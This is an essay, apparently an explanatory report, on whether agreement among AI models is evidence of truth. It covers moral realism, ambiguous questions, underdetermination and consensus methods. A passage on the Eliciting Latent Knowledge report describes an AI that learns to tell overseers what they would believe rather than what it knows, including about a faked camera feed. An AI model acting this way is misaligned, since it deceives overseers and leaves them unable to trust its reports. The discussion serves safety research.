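*Moral realists* believe in moral truths that hold independently of all our desires, approvals and value judgements, including those we would have after reflection (Street 2006, *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*). On this view, slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after thinking it over for as long as they liked. Agreement can then be evidence of moral truth, as matching thermometer readings are evidence of the temperature, but it can't make a view true.

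In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit tried to show that moral inquiry is converging. Parfit considered three rival traditions, which base morality on Kant's principles, on principles nobody could reasonably reject, or on good consequences, and argued that their best versions condemn the same acts. Parfit thought their defenders had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. But Parfit amended the theories before comparing them, so the three didn't reach the same result independently. Even if they condemn the same acts, they may disagree about why those acts are wrong.

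Realists don't have to predict convergence, because people might never discover the moral truth. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, Enoch is surprised that so many philosophers think disagreement counts against realism, and suspects that they conflate several different arguments.

*Anti-realists* deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral codes differ between societies because people live differently, not because some societies perceive objective values badly. For example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. If so, moral views should converge when ways of life do, whether or not there is any moral truth. An anti-realist can therefore accept that people's moral views are converging but deny that moral truth is the cause. Bernard Williams thought that ethical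 views might well converge, but not because they were guided by the way things are.

Realists can reply that people disagree because they have different evidence. The thesis *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* argues that this explains disputes among today's philosophers better than the absence of objective reasons for action does. But it expresses doubt that careful reflection would lead these philosophers to agree.

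*Constructivists* and *ideal-observer theorists* hold that moral truths exist but depend on what people would think under ideal conditions. An ideal-observer theorist might say that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial person would approve of it. On the constructivist view that Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would judge that they do after adjusting their principles and particular judgements until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

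If everyone would reach the same answer under the ideal conditions, their agreement would make that answer right, just as votes make a candidate the winner of an election. Agreement among today's models is more like an opinion poll. It doesn't make an answer right, but if the models respond as people would under the ideal conditions, it could help predict the answer people would reach.

Smith's theory also makes rightness depend on convergence, although Smith wants morality to be fully objective. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that, according to the earlier book, something is desirable in itself only if everyone whose desires could survive all reasoned criticism would desire it. "Everyone" had to include every possible person, because actual people might converge only by accident. Even if all actual people wanted only as much pleasure as possible, different people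 might have converged on something else.

Smith now thinks that the book failed to show that such convergence would occur. Two hypothetical philosophers, the utilitarian Shinger and the non-utilitarian Shcanlon, are both excellent. Each examines the other's premises, finds good grounds to reject them, and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and desires. To say which of them reasons ideally, we would have to know whose premises are credible. We can't identify the credible premises as the ones ideal reasoners would share, because we don't yet know who the ideal reasoners are. Smith now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

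Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, raises a different problem. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life, but they could agree on that and nothing else. Sobel calls such agreement thin. Similarly, models that all endorse "avoid unnecessary harm" may disagree about what counts as harm and when it is necessary, so an overseer would learn little about what to do from their agreement on the slogan.

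### Explanations that leave out the truth

Convergence supports realism only if people changed their minds for the right reasons. Hassan requires that they hear a sound argument, recognise that it is sound, and adopt the new view on those grounds. People also change their minds because a speaker is eloquent or attractive, or because they don't want to stand out. In an experiment by M. A. Sherif in the 1930s, people watched a spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. Their estimates of its movement differed widely at first but converged once they had to describe it to a group, even though the light was still.

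In other cases, people couldn't object effectively. A group that occupies another's land can control the schools and courts and disbelieve anyone who dissents. After some generations, both groups may share the occupiers' morals. Fine-tuning is a more extreme case because it can change a model's moral answers without presenting any argument.

Huemer argues that so many changes in values in the same direction, in so many countries, would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no moral truth behind them. But the changes weren't independent. Campaigns for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's arguments, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after the same world war.

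Even when groups converge on the same values independently, the reason may have nothing to do with truth. The online discussion *Moral realism* compares this convergence to evolution, which gave both penguins and seals flippers because both needed to move through water. Societies that depend on trade between strangers also face similar problems, and may adopt similar norms because those norms help people cooperate.

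Street uses evolution to attack realism more generally. People almost everywhere judge that they have stronger duties to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who help them. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. Natural selection has therefore had an enormous, if indirect, influence on what people value. A realist has to explain how this influence relates to the independent moral truths, and Street argues that both possible answers fail.

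Suppose the realist says that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth. Then our values could match that truth only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda by drifting with the wind and tides. The realist may reply that reflection can correct our values. Street answers that people can only assess some of their value judgements by relying on others, so if evolution distorted them all, the judgements we used to correct the rest would be distorted too.

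Evolution might instead have favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, as it favoured fast cheetahs. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a better one is that parents who felt they should protect their children did so, and more of their children survived. The feeling worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and whether it was true plays no part in the explanation. Street prefers this hypothesis because it is simpler and clearer, and explains more about why people have these values rather than others.

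Street doesn't conclude that nothing is valuable. If values depend on our attitudes, the forces that shaped those attitudes needn't have led us away from the truth. Street also admits that the evolutionary story is partly speculative.

*Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) defends realism by considering what follows if a particular value claim is true and what follows if it is false. If it is true, a realist can accept one side of the dilemma, and if it is false, the other. Skarsaune argues that the dilemma therefore gives realists nothing new to worry about. That may save realism, but an overseer who doesn't know whether the claim is true still can't tell whether people's agreement is a reliable guide.

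### How much evidence shared text leaves

The strength of any evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the view were true than if it were false. This is the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(agreement if true) / P(agreement if false).

Suppose each of five independent inquirers would accept a moral view with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. If all five accept the view, the combined ratio is 1.75⁵, or about 16, which raises a probability of 50% to 94%.

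Suppose instead that five models learned from the same text, most of which supports the view, and that they would all accept it with probability 0.90 if it were true and 0.88 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.02, so a 50% probability that the view is true rises only to 50.6%. The models agree much more strongly than the independent inquirers, but their agreement is almost no evidence for the view, because they would probably have agreed even if it were false.

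These numbers are only illustrative, and a realist may find them unfair. If people have some ability to recognise moral truths, their writing should reflect it, and models could pick it up. Suppose, then, that human writing supports a view with probability 0.8 if the view is true and 0.4 if it is false. The models all accept the view with probability 0.95 if the writing supports it, and 0.05 otherwise. Then

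P(agreement if true) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77,

P(agreement if false) = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41.

The ratio is about 1.9. If the truth can affect the models' answers only through what people have written, the ratio can't exceed 2, the ratio for the writing itself, however many models the overseer asks. An overseer who already knows what people have written then learns nothing more about the moral question from the models.

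Because the models have a common origin, their agreement can be no stronger evidence of moral truth than human opinion is. Street's argument challenges human opinion itself as evidence. If Street is right that people would have had the same values whatever the independent moral truths were, the 0.8 and 0.4 become equal, and the ratio is exactly 1.

Constructivists have a stronger case for treating agreement as evidence of moral truth. If human attitudes help determine what is right, human writing is evidence of what is right, and training on that writing is a sensible way to learn it. Constructivists still have to allow for the difference between what people have written and what they would think under ideal conditions.

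### The comparison with mathematics

Realists can reply that this reasoning would discredit mathematics too. Evolution shaped people's ability to count, and models learned arithmetic from shared text, yet few people think these origins make their agreement that 7 is prime suspect. It is also just as hard to say what people would have believed if 7 weren't prime as it is to say what they would have believed if cruelty weren't wrong.

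The reply shows that a common origin isn't enough to discredit a belief. Students who learned from the same accurate textbook will agree and be right. The belief's credibility depends on whether the source is reliable, and in mathematics we can check this without counting who agrees. Anyone can check that 7 is prime by trying to divide it by smaller numbers, and a program can check a long proof.

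The evolutionary explanations of counting and of valuing one's children also differ. If two lions enter a cave and one leaves, an ancestor who concludes that the cave is empty may get eaten by the lion still inside. So we have to mention the number of lions to explain why counting correctly was an advantage, but we can explain why valuing one's children was an advantage by describing only what parents did as a result. A critic could object that abstract numbers had nothing to do with the ancestor's death, but an overseer who wants correct sums doesn't need to know whether numbers exist.

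Moral principles are better compared to axioms, the starting assumptions of mathematics, than to theorems. A program can show that a theorem follows from certain axioms, but not that the axioms are true. If models accept an axiom because mathematicians do, their agreement adds little evidence that it is true. Similarly, specifying the moral principle by which a question should be answered doesn't show that the principle is true.

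Another version of the reply compares moral reasons with reasons for belief. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common objection to Street is that the argument, if it works, also refutes realism about what we have reason to believe. Many philosophers find that conclusion much harder to accept. This challenge is more serious than the one from mathematics, because Street's own preference for the simpler hypothesis is a judgement about what to believe, and no program can check it. If the objection succeeds, people's moral judgements might track independent truths after all, but the models' agreement would still be no better evidence than the human opinion it came from.

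### Moral questions before a jury

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that large majorities are almost infallible, but only if there is a correct answer for them to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't require moral realism. The correct answer could be set by a moral standard that a society has constructed, as long as the standard existed before the vote and didn't depend on how the group was chosen or how it deliberated or voted.

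The other conditions are harder to meet. The encyclopedia describes a tension between the jurors' independence and their competence. Their votes may be independent given common causes, such as shared evidence. But the theorem then requires each juror to be right more than half the time even when those causes are misleading, which is when jurors are likely to be wrong.

For example, suppose that models' training text points to the right answer on 60% of moral questions and misleads on the rest. Each model is right 90% of the time on the first group and 20% of the time on the second, so a single model is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the time overall. If 101 such models were fully independent, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But because they learn from the same text, their majority would be right on almost every question where the text helps and wrong on almost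 every question where it misleads. It would therefore be right about 60% of the time, slightly less often than a single model.

The decisions of national parliaments also give some reason to doubt that people meet the theorem's conditions. If legislators were usually right about moral truths that are the same everywhere, and their votes were independent enough, large parliaments should mostly reach the same decisions about euthanasia or same-sex marriage. But some have legalised them and others have refused. A moral realist could reply that the right law depends on local conditions, but those conditions would have to explain a great many differences.

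Jurors must also answer the same question. One model may report what most people think, another may follow its developer's rule, and a third may apply a moral theory. Even if all three answer that euthanasia should be legal, the overseer doesn't have a unanimous verdict, because each answered a different question.

### Agreement that would count for a realist

Agreement among models would be better evidence of moral truth if the models had started from different values. Researchers could train models on the writings of moral traditions that had little contact, or deliberately give them opposing values, and then have them reason about a disputed question. If the models reached the same view, their starting values couldn't explain it. The existing evidence is not encouraging, because the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained moved towards the stances in their training data. However, the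 researchers didn't then ask the models to try to reach agreement through argument.

The shared view would also have to survive criticism. A model that drops its view after reading a good objection may be responding to the reasoning or just to confident prose. Researchers could test this by giving it equally fluent but unsound arguments for the opposite view. If these changed its answers as often as sound ones did, its convergence with other models wouldn't meet Hassan's conditions. The view must also be specific enough to decide real cases, and the models must not have been rewarded for agreeing.

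*Preliminary evidence for value convergence in AI models* reports a small experiment that tested whether three models, when considering a proposal to capture and exploit creatures called the Veth, would reason from the creatures' behaviour to their interests. Over 20 trials each, the rate of convergence was 60% for Llama 3.3 70B, 75% for Qwen 3 32B and 80% for Llama 4 Scout. This is weak evidence of moral truth because all three models had learned from human writing, which contains many arguments against exploiting animals, so they didn't start from different values.

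Even a much better experiment would not rule out anti-realist explanations. Models that started with different values might still have learned the same methods of argument from people, or found the same norms useful for cooperation. But their agreement would be harder to explain without moral truth than agreement among today's models is.

### Wei Dai and Yudkowsky

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries about how AI systems will handle philosophical questions. According to the page *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?*, people have made progress in philosophy but have no procedure that guarantees more, and an AI with bad assumptions about ethics or decision theory could still be capable enough to cause a disaster. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether AI systems' philosophical competence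 will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

If models had all learned the same bad assumption, their agreement wouldn't reveal it. To solve this, Dai proposes understanding philosophical progress well enough to turn it into a formal method. An overseer could then judge how the models reached their answer, as well as whether they agree.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It argues that AI systems should become very good at philosophy because people are already reasonably good at it. It adds that if moral truth depends on what people would value under ideal conditions, AI should find it more easily, because this is verifiable. That may be true in principle, but in practice an overseer can test a model's predictions about how people will respond to a new argument, not about what everyone would value after unlimited reflection.

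In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used convergence differently, to define a goal for a very advanced AI. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the proposal, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together", and then find where those wishes converge. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act on the wishes only to the extent that most existing people would come to share them. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else.

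The proposal aims to find wishes that people would share, not to use convergence as evidence of an independent moral truth, so the objections from common origin matter less. Growing up together would make people's views less independent, but the shared experience may help to produce shared wishes. The proposal also requires much less than Smith did, since only most existing people have to converge, even if other possible people would want something else.

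A panel of models could help with this goal only by predicting what people would want under ideal conditions. Whether a prediction is correct is a factual question, at least if those conditions are specific enough to give it one answer. But the models could all make the same mistake, such as predicting considered wishes that are too close to the opinions people have already written down.

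## Ambiguous and underdetermined questions

Questions can lack a single right answer even when no values are in dispute. A question about football or a company's sales may be ambiguous or underdetermined, and models can still give the same answer.

### How a default reading produces agreement

Suppose an overseer asks three models "How many World Cups has Germany won?" and the following happens:

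1. The question has at least three readings, with the answers four (men), two (women) and six (both).
2. Each model adopts the men's reading without saying so. This is its *default reading*.
3. Each model recalls the men's total correctly.
4. All three models answer "four".

The models' agreement is some evidence that the men's total is four, because mistaken totals would probably have differed. It also shows that the models share a default interpretation, but it is no evidence that the question was about men's football.

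Suppose two models each independently adopt the men's reading with probability 0.9 and the women's with probability 0.1, and never make a mistake about football. They agree 82% of the time, and almost 99% of those agreements are on "four". The two-model formula with k = 1 estimates each model's accuracy at 90%, although every answer is correct on the reading the model adopted. The 90% is how often each model adopts the men's reading. For someone writing a history of women's football, only about 1% of the models' agreements are on the number they need.

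A shared default can still be useful. If nine in ten people who ask this question mean the men's team, and models have learned this from how people write, then the models' shared interpretation is a good guess about what an unknown user means.

However, matching answers don't always show that models read a question the same way. According to allAfrica's *2026 FIFA World Cup Awards* (2026), Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the men's final in July. Spain also won the latest women's tournament, in 2023. So two models can both answer "Spain" to "Who won the last World Cup?" even if one takes it to mean the men's tournament and the other the women's. A third model, with training text that ends before July 2026, might also take it to mean the men's tournament but answer "Argentina", the 2022 champion.

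### Whether models ask what the question means

Even simple factual questions are often ambiguous. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,042 questions from a standard test of general knowledge and found that over half were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply given the questions, the models answered more than 95% of the time, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often.

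The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it may be smaller than it looks. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success at noticing ambiguity came from using the label too readily. They were also old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Su and Cardie suspect that training discourages clarifying questions because raters prefer direct answers, but they didn't test this.

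Newer models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification, and some of their questions are unnecessary. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), AI agents carried out simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In *LHAW* (2026), a model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

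Models also tend to guess on programming tasks. Nearly all the models in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) asked fewer questions than the tasks required, and reasoning for longer didn't make them ask more. *ClarEval* (2026) found that, when a model had only one turn, the most common failure was to assume the most likely meaning and write the code. For instance, a model told to "clean up" some data might delete every row with a missing value. Developers can train models to ask better questions, though. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model that matched GPT-5's success on vague programming requests with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

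An overseer who counts answers can easily overlook what a clarifying question reveals. If two models answer "four" and a third asks "Men's or women's?", the overseer would count two matching answers and one non-answer, even though only the third response shows that the question has two readings.

### Choices hidden in a calculation

A model might give only one answer because it can't work out the other. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested this with requests for figures from a database, which a model answers by writing an SQL query. For example, "the average rental price per day" can mean two things. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. But dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50.

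The researchers wrote 204 sets of three requests. The requests in each set differed only in this kind of choice. One left the choice open, and the other two each specified one interpretation. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with a prompt that asked them to state any important assumption and to give queries that fit other interpretations.

The models answered the specific requests correctly in 80–98% of sets. Their usual problem with the open request was that they didn't report the other interpretation, even though the prompt asked for it. In sets where the model could compute both interpretations, Sonnet returned both 58% of the time, Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and Luna 15%. Across all the sets, the models mentioned that there was a choice in only 38–70%. They almost never mentioned a choice when the wording had already settled it.

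In 61 of the sets, one interpretation was the usual one in two standard tests, BIRD and Spider. When a model's main answer in these sets matched either interpretation, it matched the usual one 76–91% of the time. The usual interpretation also needs simpler SQL, so the models may have been following a convention or just writing the shorter query.

On BIRD's own questions, the models' answers more often differed from the answer key. The key lists one hero for "Who is the tallest superhero?", although two are tied. All four models returned both, so BIRD marks them wrong. Another question asks how many patients with a certain diagnosis have a normal protein level. The key gives 780, the number of laboratory records, while the models gave 37, the number of patients. Xu and colleagues found 17 questions on which all four models chose the interpretation not used in the key. On 79 questions where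 both interpretations were valid, accepting either one raised the models' accuracy from 25% to 57%.

Most people would probably side with the models about the patients. If so, the models' unanimity is evidence of how people ordinarily use the words, which is a reason to doubt the answer key. Their unanimity is weaker evidence about the superheroes, since someone who asks for the tallest may want one name or everyone tied for tallest.

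### Two models and the word "not"

The clearest case of a shared default involves the word "not". Suppose that Ann comes to a party exactly when Ben does not, and Ben comes exactly when Ann does not. There are two possible outcomes, Ann alone or Ben alone. Whoever comes brings a cake. Logicians have several formal ways to answer questions about such rules:

- The *credulous* reading accepts a statement that is true in at least one possible outcome.
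- The *skeptical* reading accepts only a statement that is true in every possible outcome.
- The *well-founded* reading calls a statement undefined if it depends on an unresolved loop like this one.
- *Negation as failure* treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. Here the attempt never ends, because each guest's attendance depends on the other's.

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models 120 sets of rules without specifying a reading. On all 120, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer. They gave a definite answer only if it held in every possible outcome. If it varied, or if the rules had no consistent outcome, they answered that it could not be determined. Applied to the party, this default matches none of the formal readings on both questions:

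| Question | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | The two models' default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ann come? | Yes | No | Undefined | Cannot be determined |
| Is there cake? | Yes | Yes | Undefined | Yes |

On 30 of the 120 items, all four formal readings give the same answer, so only the other 90 test which reading a model adopts. The two models' agreement on all 90 is still remarkable. Both scored 100% when the researchers told them which reading to use, so they were able to use the other readings. Three weaker models with downloadable weights did not share a default reading.

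The models' shared default is sensible, and a careful person might answer the same way. But a benefits office may have to grant a claim if any admissible interpretation of its rules supports it (the credulous standard). If a model used its default instead, the office wouldn't find out by asking a second model with the same default.

### Where default readings come from

Models likely prefer some readings partly because those readings occur more often in the training text. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the readings of names that models preferred correlated with how often those readings appeared in training data. It also reports signs that models sometimes stick to a prominent reading after someone has specified another, perhaps because they lack the facts needed for the other one. For example, a model trained on little text about women's football is unlikely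 to be able to answer "two".

Assistant training appears to narrow the range further. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) had models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences 50 times each to show which readings they chose. Most models trained to follow instructions leaned strongly towards one reading. This suggests that a model can lose some of its variety during this training, even if its original training text contained several readings.

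### When the evidence fits several answers

Even a clearly worded question can be underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. Suppose a hypothesis H and background assumptions A together predict an observation, and the observation doesn't occur. It follows only that H and A aren't both true, so a scientist can give up either. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all our beliefs about the world, and held that we can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others. This is known as the Duhem–Quine argument.

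In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus wasn't following the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Either the laws were wrong or something was missing from the calculations, such as an undiscovered planet. Some astronomers kept the laws and predicted a new planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions, so in 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed another unseen planet. That planet didn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. A panel of astronomers who trusted Newton would have agreed on an unseen planet both times, but they would have been right only about Uranus.

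Quine's argument concerns what logic allows. It may still be unreasonable to save a theory by inventing one excuse after another. Philosophers disagree about how many attitudes to a claim can be rational given the same evidence. According to the *uniqueness thesis*, only one can be, whether it is belief, disbelief, suspended judgement or a particular degree of confidence. *Permissivists* think that several can be.

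Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 by arguing that if the evidence permits a juror to believe either that a defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, weighing it seems no better than taking a pill that produces one of those beliefs at random. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that jurors weigh evidence by standards they think reliable, and have no reason to think the pill reliable. Thomas Kelly draws on William James's remark that gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones are different goals. Someone who cares more about gaining true beliefs may believe a claim on evidence that leads a more cautious person to suspend judgement, and neither seems irrational.

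The dispute affects what agreement on the sequence 1, 2, 4 could show. The doubling rule and the pancake rule both produce 1, 2, 4 with certainty, but the next number is 8 under doubling and 7 under the pancake rule. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and seeing the sequence doesn't change the odds between the two rules. A model that starts out treating doubling as nine times as likely as the pancake rule will still do so after seeing it. If several models answer 8, they agree because of the odds they started with.

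If uniqueness is true, only one set of starting odds is rational, given everything else the models have learned. Those odds might favor doubling because it is much more common in the sequences people write. The models' agreement could then show what the evidence supports, if they weigh it well and don't just share a bias. It still wouldn't show that 8 is right, since evidence can support a false answer, as it did with Mercury. The one rational attitude might also be 90% confidence in 8, or no opinion, and an overseer who demands a single number can't tell which attitude the models' answers reflect.

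If permissivism is true, agreement among models may show only that they share standards that other rational inquirers could reject. Agreement among models with very different standards would mean more, because the evidence would then seem to leave little room for choice.

### Rules that fit the same training data

Training poses the same problem on a larger scale, because many different rules can fit the training examples equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that perform equally well on test examples of the same kind as the training data. They found that such models could behave very differently in real use, even when their training differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's random starting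 point.

Later work found the same problem in small language models. In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024), researchers trained three models on strings such as "aaabbb", in which a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's. They then tested whether the models would still follow one of this pattern's rules when given strings that broke the pattern. Two of the models had received extra training that either helped or hindered this. All three predicted strings that fit the pattern equally well but differed widely on strings that broke it.

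To agree on an underdetermined question, then, models need a shared inductive bias, meaning a tendency to favour some of the rules that fit over others. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) measured such biases in GPT-3 models by giving them labelled examples that two features explained equally well. Suppose every review labelled 1 is positive and ends with an exclamation mark, and every review labelled 0 is negative and doesn't. The examples can't settle how to label an angry review that ends with an exclamation mark. The models showed a strong bias toward labelling by sentiment rather than punctuation. Most people would also label by sentiment, so such a bias is easily mistaken for knowledge of the right answer.

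A model that settles on one rule may still assign probability to answers that follow from others. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) used number sequences with several valid continuations. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if each number is four more than the last, but with 15 under a less familiar rule for combining binary digits. In separate conversations, they asked a model for the next number and for the rule. The two answers were consistent 67–82% of the time, depending on the model, whereas choosing at random among valid answers would have given 9–15%. The one model whose probabilities they could inspect usually ranked other valid continuations above invalid ones. If each model on a panel always gives its most likely answer, the panel's answers won't show those alternatives.

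### Learning from contradictory answers

Training data can also contain two rival systems of answers, one true and one false. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models prefer the true one. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In some training sets, the errors were random. In others, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem, so the wrong answers formed a coherent system.

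Krestnikov divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the correct answer and all possible errors. Comparing the correct answer with just one error would have been misleading. Suppose there are 12 possible errors, and a model that only copies the frequencies in its training data gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The correct answer would win every comparison with a single error, even though the model has no preference for truth. Under Krestnikov's measure, this model scores 50%.

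| Errors in the training data | Score at 86 million parameters | Scores at 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One coherent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Varied, but predictable from a digit in the problem | Not tested | 43.1–44.7% |

The models modestly preferred correct answers to random errors, but not to a coherent false system. The correct answers' share was slightly below 50% at 86 million parameters, mostly because the false answers were shorter. In the last row, the models could learn which error went with which problem, and the correct answer's share fell below half. They may have been less confident about the mathematics rather than preferring the false answers, since the correct answer was still more likely than the particular error they had seen.

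When the false system was more common than the true one in the training data, models usually preferred the false answer. They did so in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Several models trained on such data would tend to agree on the false system, but the argument from agreement requires their errors to differ.

The title suggests that models prefer truth because it is simpler to store, but Krestnikov's controls didn't support this, and the revised paper withdraws the claim that more complicated false rules do worse. Models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for truth in the main experiment. The correct answer did beat one coherent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, with a score of 55.6%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which learn from far more varied text, where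 a false arithmetic might conflict with shop receipts and engineering manuals.

### Restricting the goal to unambiguous questions

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by limiting which questions an AI has to answer well. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to reveal its latent knowledge when people can't check it. In their example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The AI's internal calculations could still reflect the theft, so the owner wants an honest answer to "Is the diamond still there?"

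When an AI is trained on easy cases, the part that answers questions could learn to report what the AI has worked out, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both rules give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training data doesn't determine which one it learns. The answers differ when the thief takes the diamond and fools the camera. Two AIs that had both learned to predict people's beliefs would then agree that the diamond was safe.

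Christiano and colleagues limit their goal to questions that already make sense to people and that would have an unambiguous answer for someone who understood the situation. The diamond question qualifies. "Is that really a strawberry?" may not qualify if an AI assembled the object from atoms, because people have never had to decide which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. "How good are the consequences of this action?" is well outside the goal.

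This restriction limits the questions to those with one right answer. Researchers can then reject a training method when it gives a plainly wrong answer, without first settling a philosophical dispute. The restriction also lets training tolerate arbitrary differences between acceptable answers. One proposal penalises an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative.

The authors think there is a good chance that such questions are enough for safety. If AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to think, people can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. And if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. A critic could object that some dangers produce no such clear sign. The authors accept that their approach wouldn't detect subtle manipulation of people's values, and suggest handling it separately with methods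 they call unproven.

Agreement among models could support an answer within these limits, as long as the models hadn't all learned to predict what people believe. But someone must first decide that the question is unambiguous. In the proposed training procedure, a person does this by choosing questions that they think have unambiguous answers, and they can be wrong. Someone who has only watched men's football would accept "How many World Cups has Germany won?" as unambiguous, and would have no reason to reconsider if three models all answered "four".

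## What the pattern of answers alone can show

An overseer who can't tell from a question whether it has one right answer might hope to tell from the answers. Perhaps models that know a fact agree in a different way from models that share a custom. Anthropologists have a similar problem, because in an unfamiliar society they often know neither the answers to their questions nor which local people know them.

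### Working out the answer key from agreement

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, offered a solution that became known as cultural consensus theory. From a table of answers to many questions, it estimates both the answer key and each respondent's *competence*, which is the share of the answers that the respondent knows. It makes three assumptions:

1. All the respondents share one answer key.
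2. Given that key, they answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same answers or guess luckily.
3. The questions are about equally difficult, so each respondent has the same competence on all of them.

Respondents who don't know an answer pick one of the L options at random. Two respondents with competences D₁ and D₂ both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a random guess matches the other person's answer one time in L. So they agree with probability

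D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L.

If both competences are 0.9 and there are four options, this is 0.81 + 0.19/4 = 0.8575. Someone who knows 90% of the answers and guesses the rest is right 92.5% of the time, and the two-model formula gives the same figure for two models with that accuracy.

A researcher can also use the formula in reverse. If two respondents agree at a rate M, then D₁D₂ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1). One pair gives only the product of two competences, but three respondents make three pairs, which is enough to find each competence. Suppose the product is 0.72 for Ann and Ben, 0.63 for Ann and Carl, and 0.56 for Ben and Carl. Then the competences must be 0.9 for Ann, 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Carl.

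The last step is to infer the key, giving more weight to competent respondents. On a true-or-false question, someone with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time and someone with a competence of 0.2 is right 60% of the time. If the first says "true" and the second says "false", the odds that the answer is "true" are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1.

To test the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. They estimated each student's competence without using the answer key, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the competences calculated from the students' real scores. The method also recovered the right answers to 39 of the 40 questions, and to 37 when it used only four of the students, two of them weak.

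When the method used all 41 students' answers, its only error was to mark as true the statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* had the surname Burton. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students thought the statement was true. Romney and colleagues admit that they can't fully guard against such errors, because the method counts any answer that competent respondents share as knowledge, even if it is a mistake.

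### The same number for facts and customs

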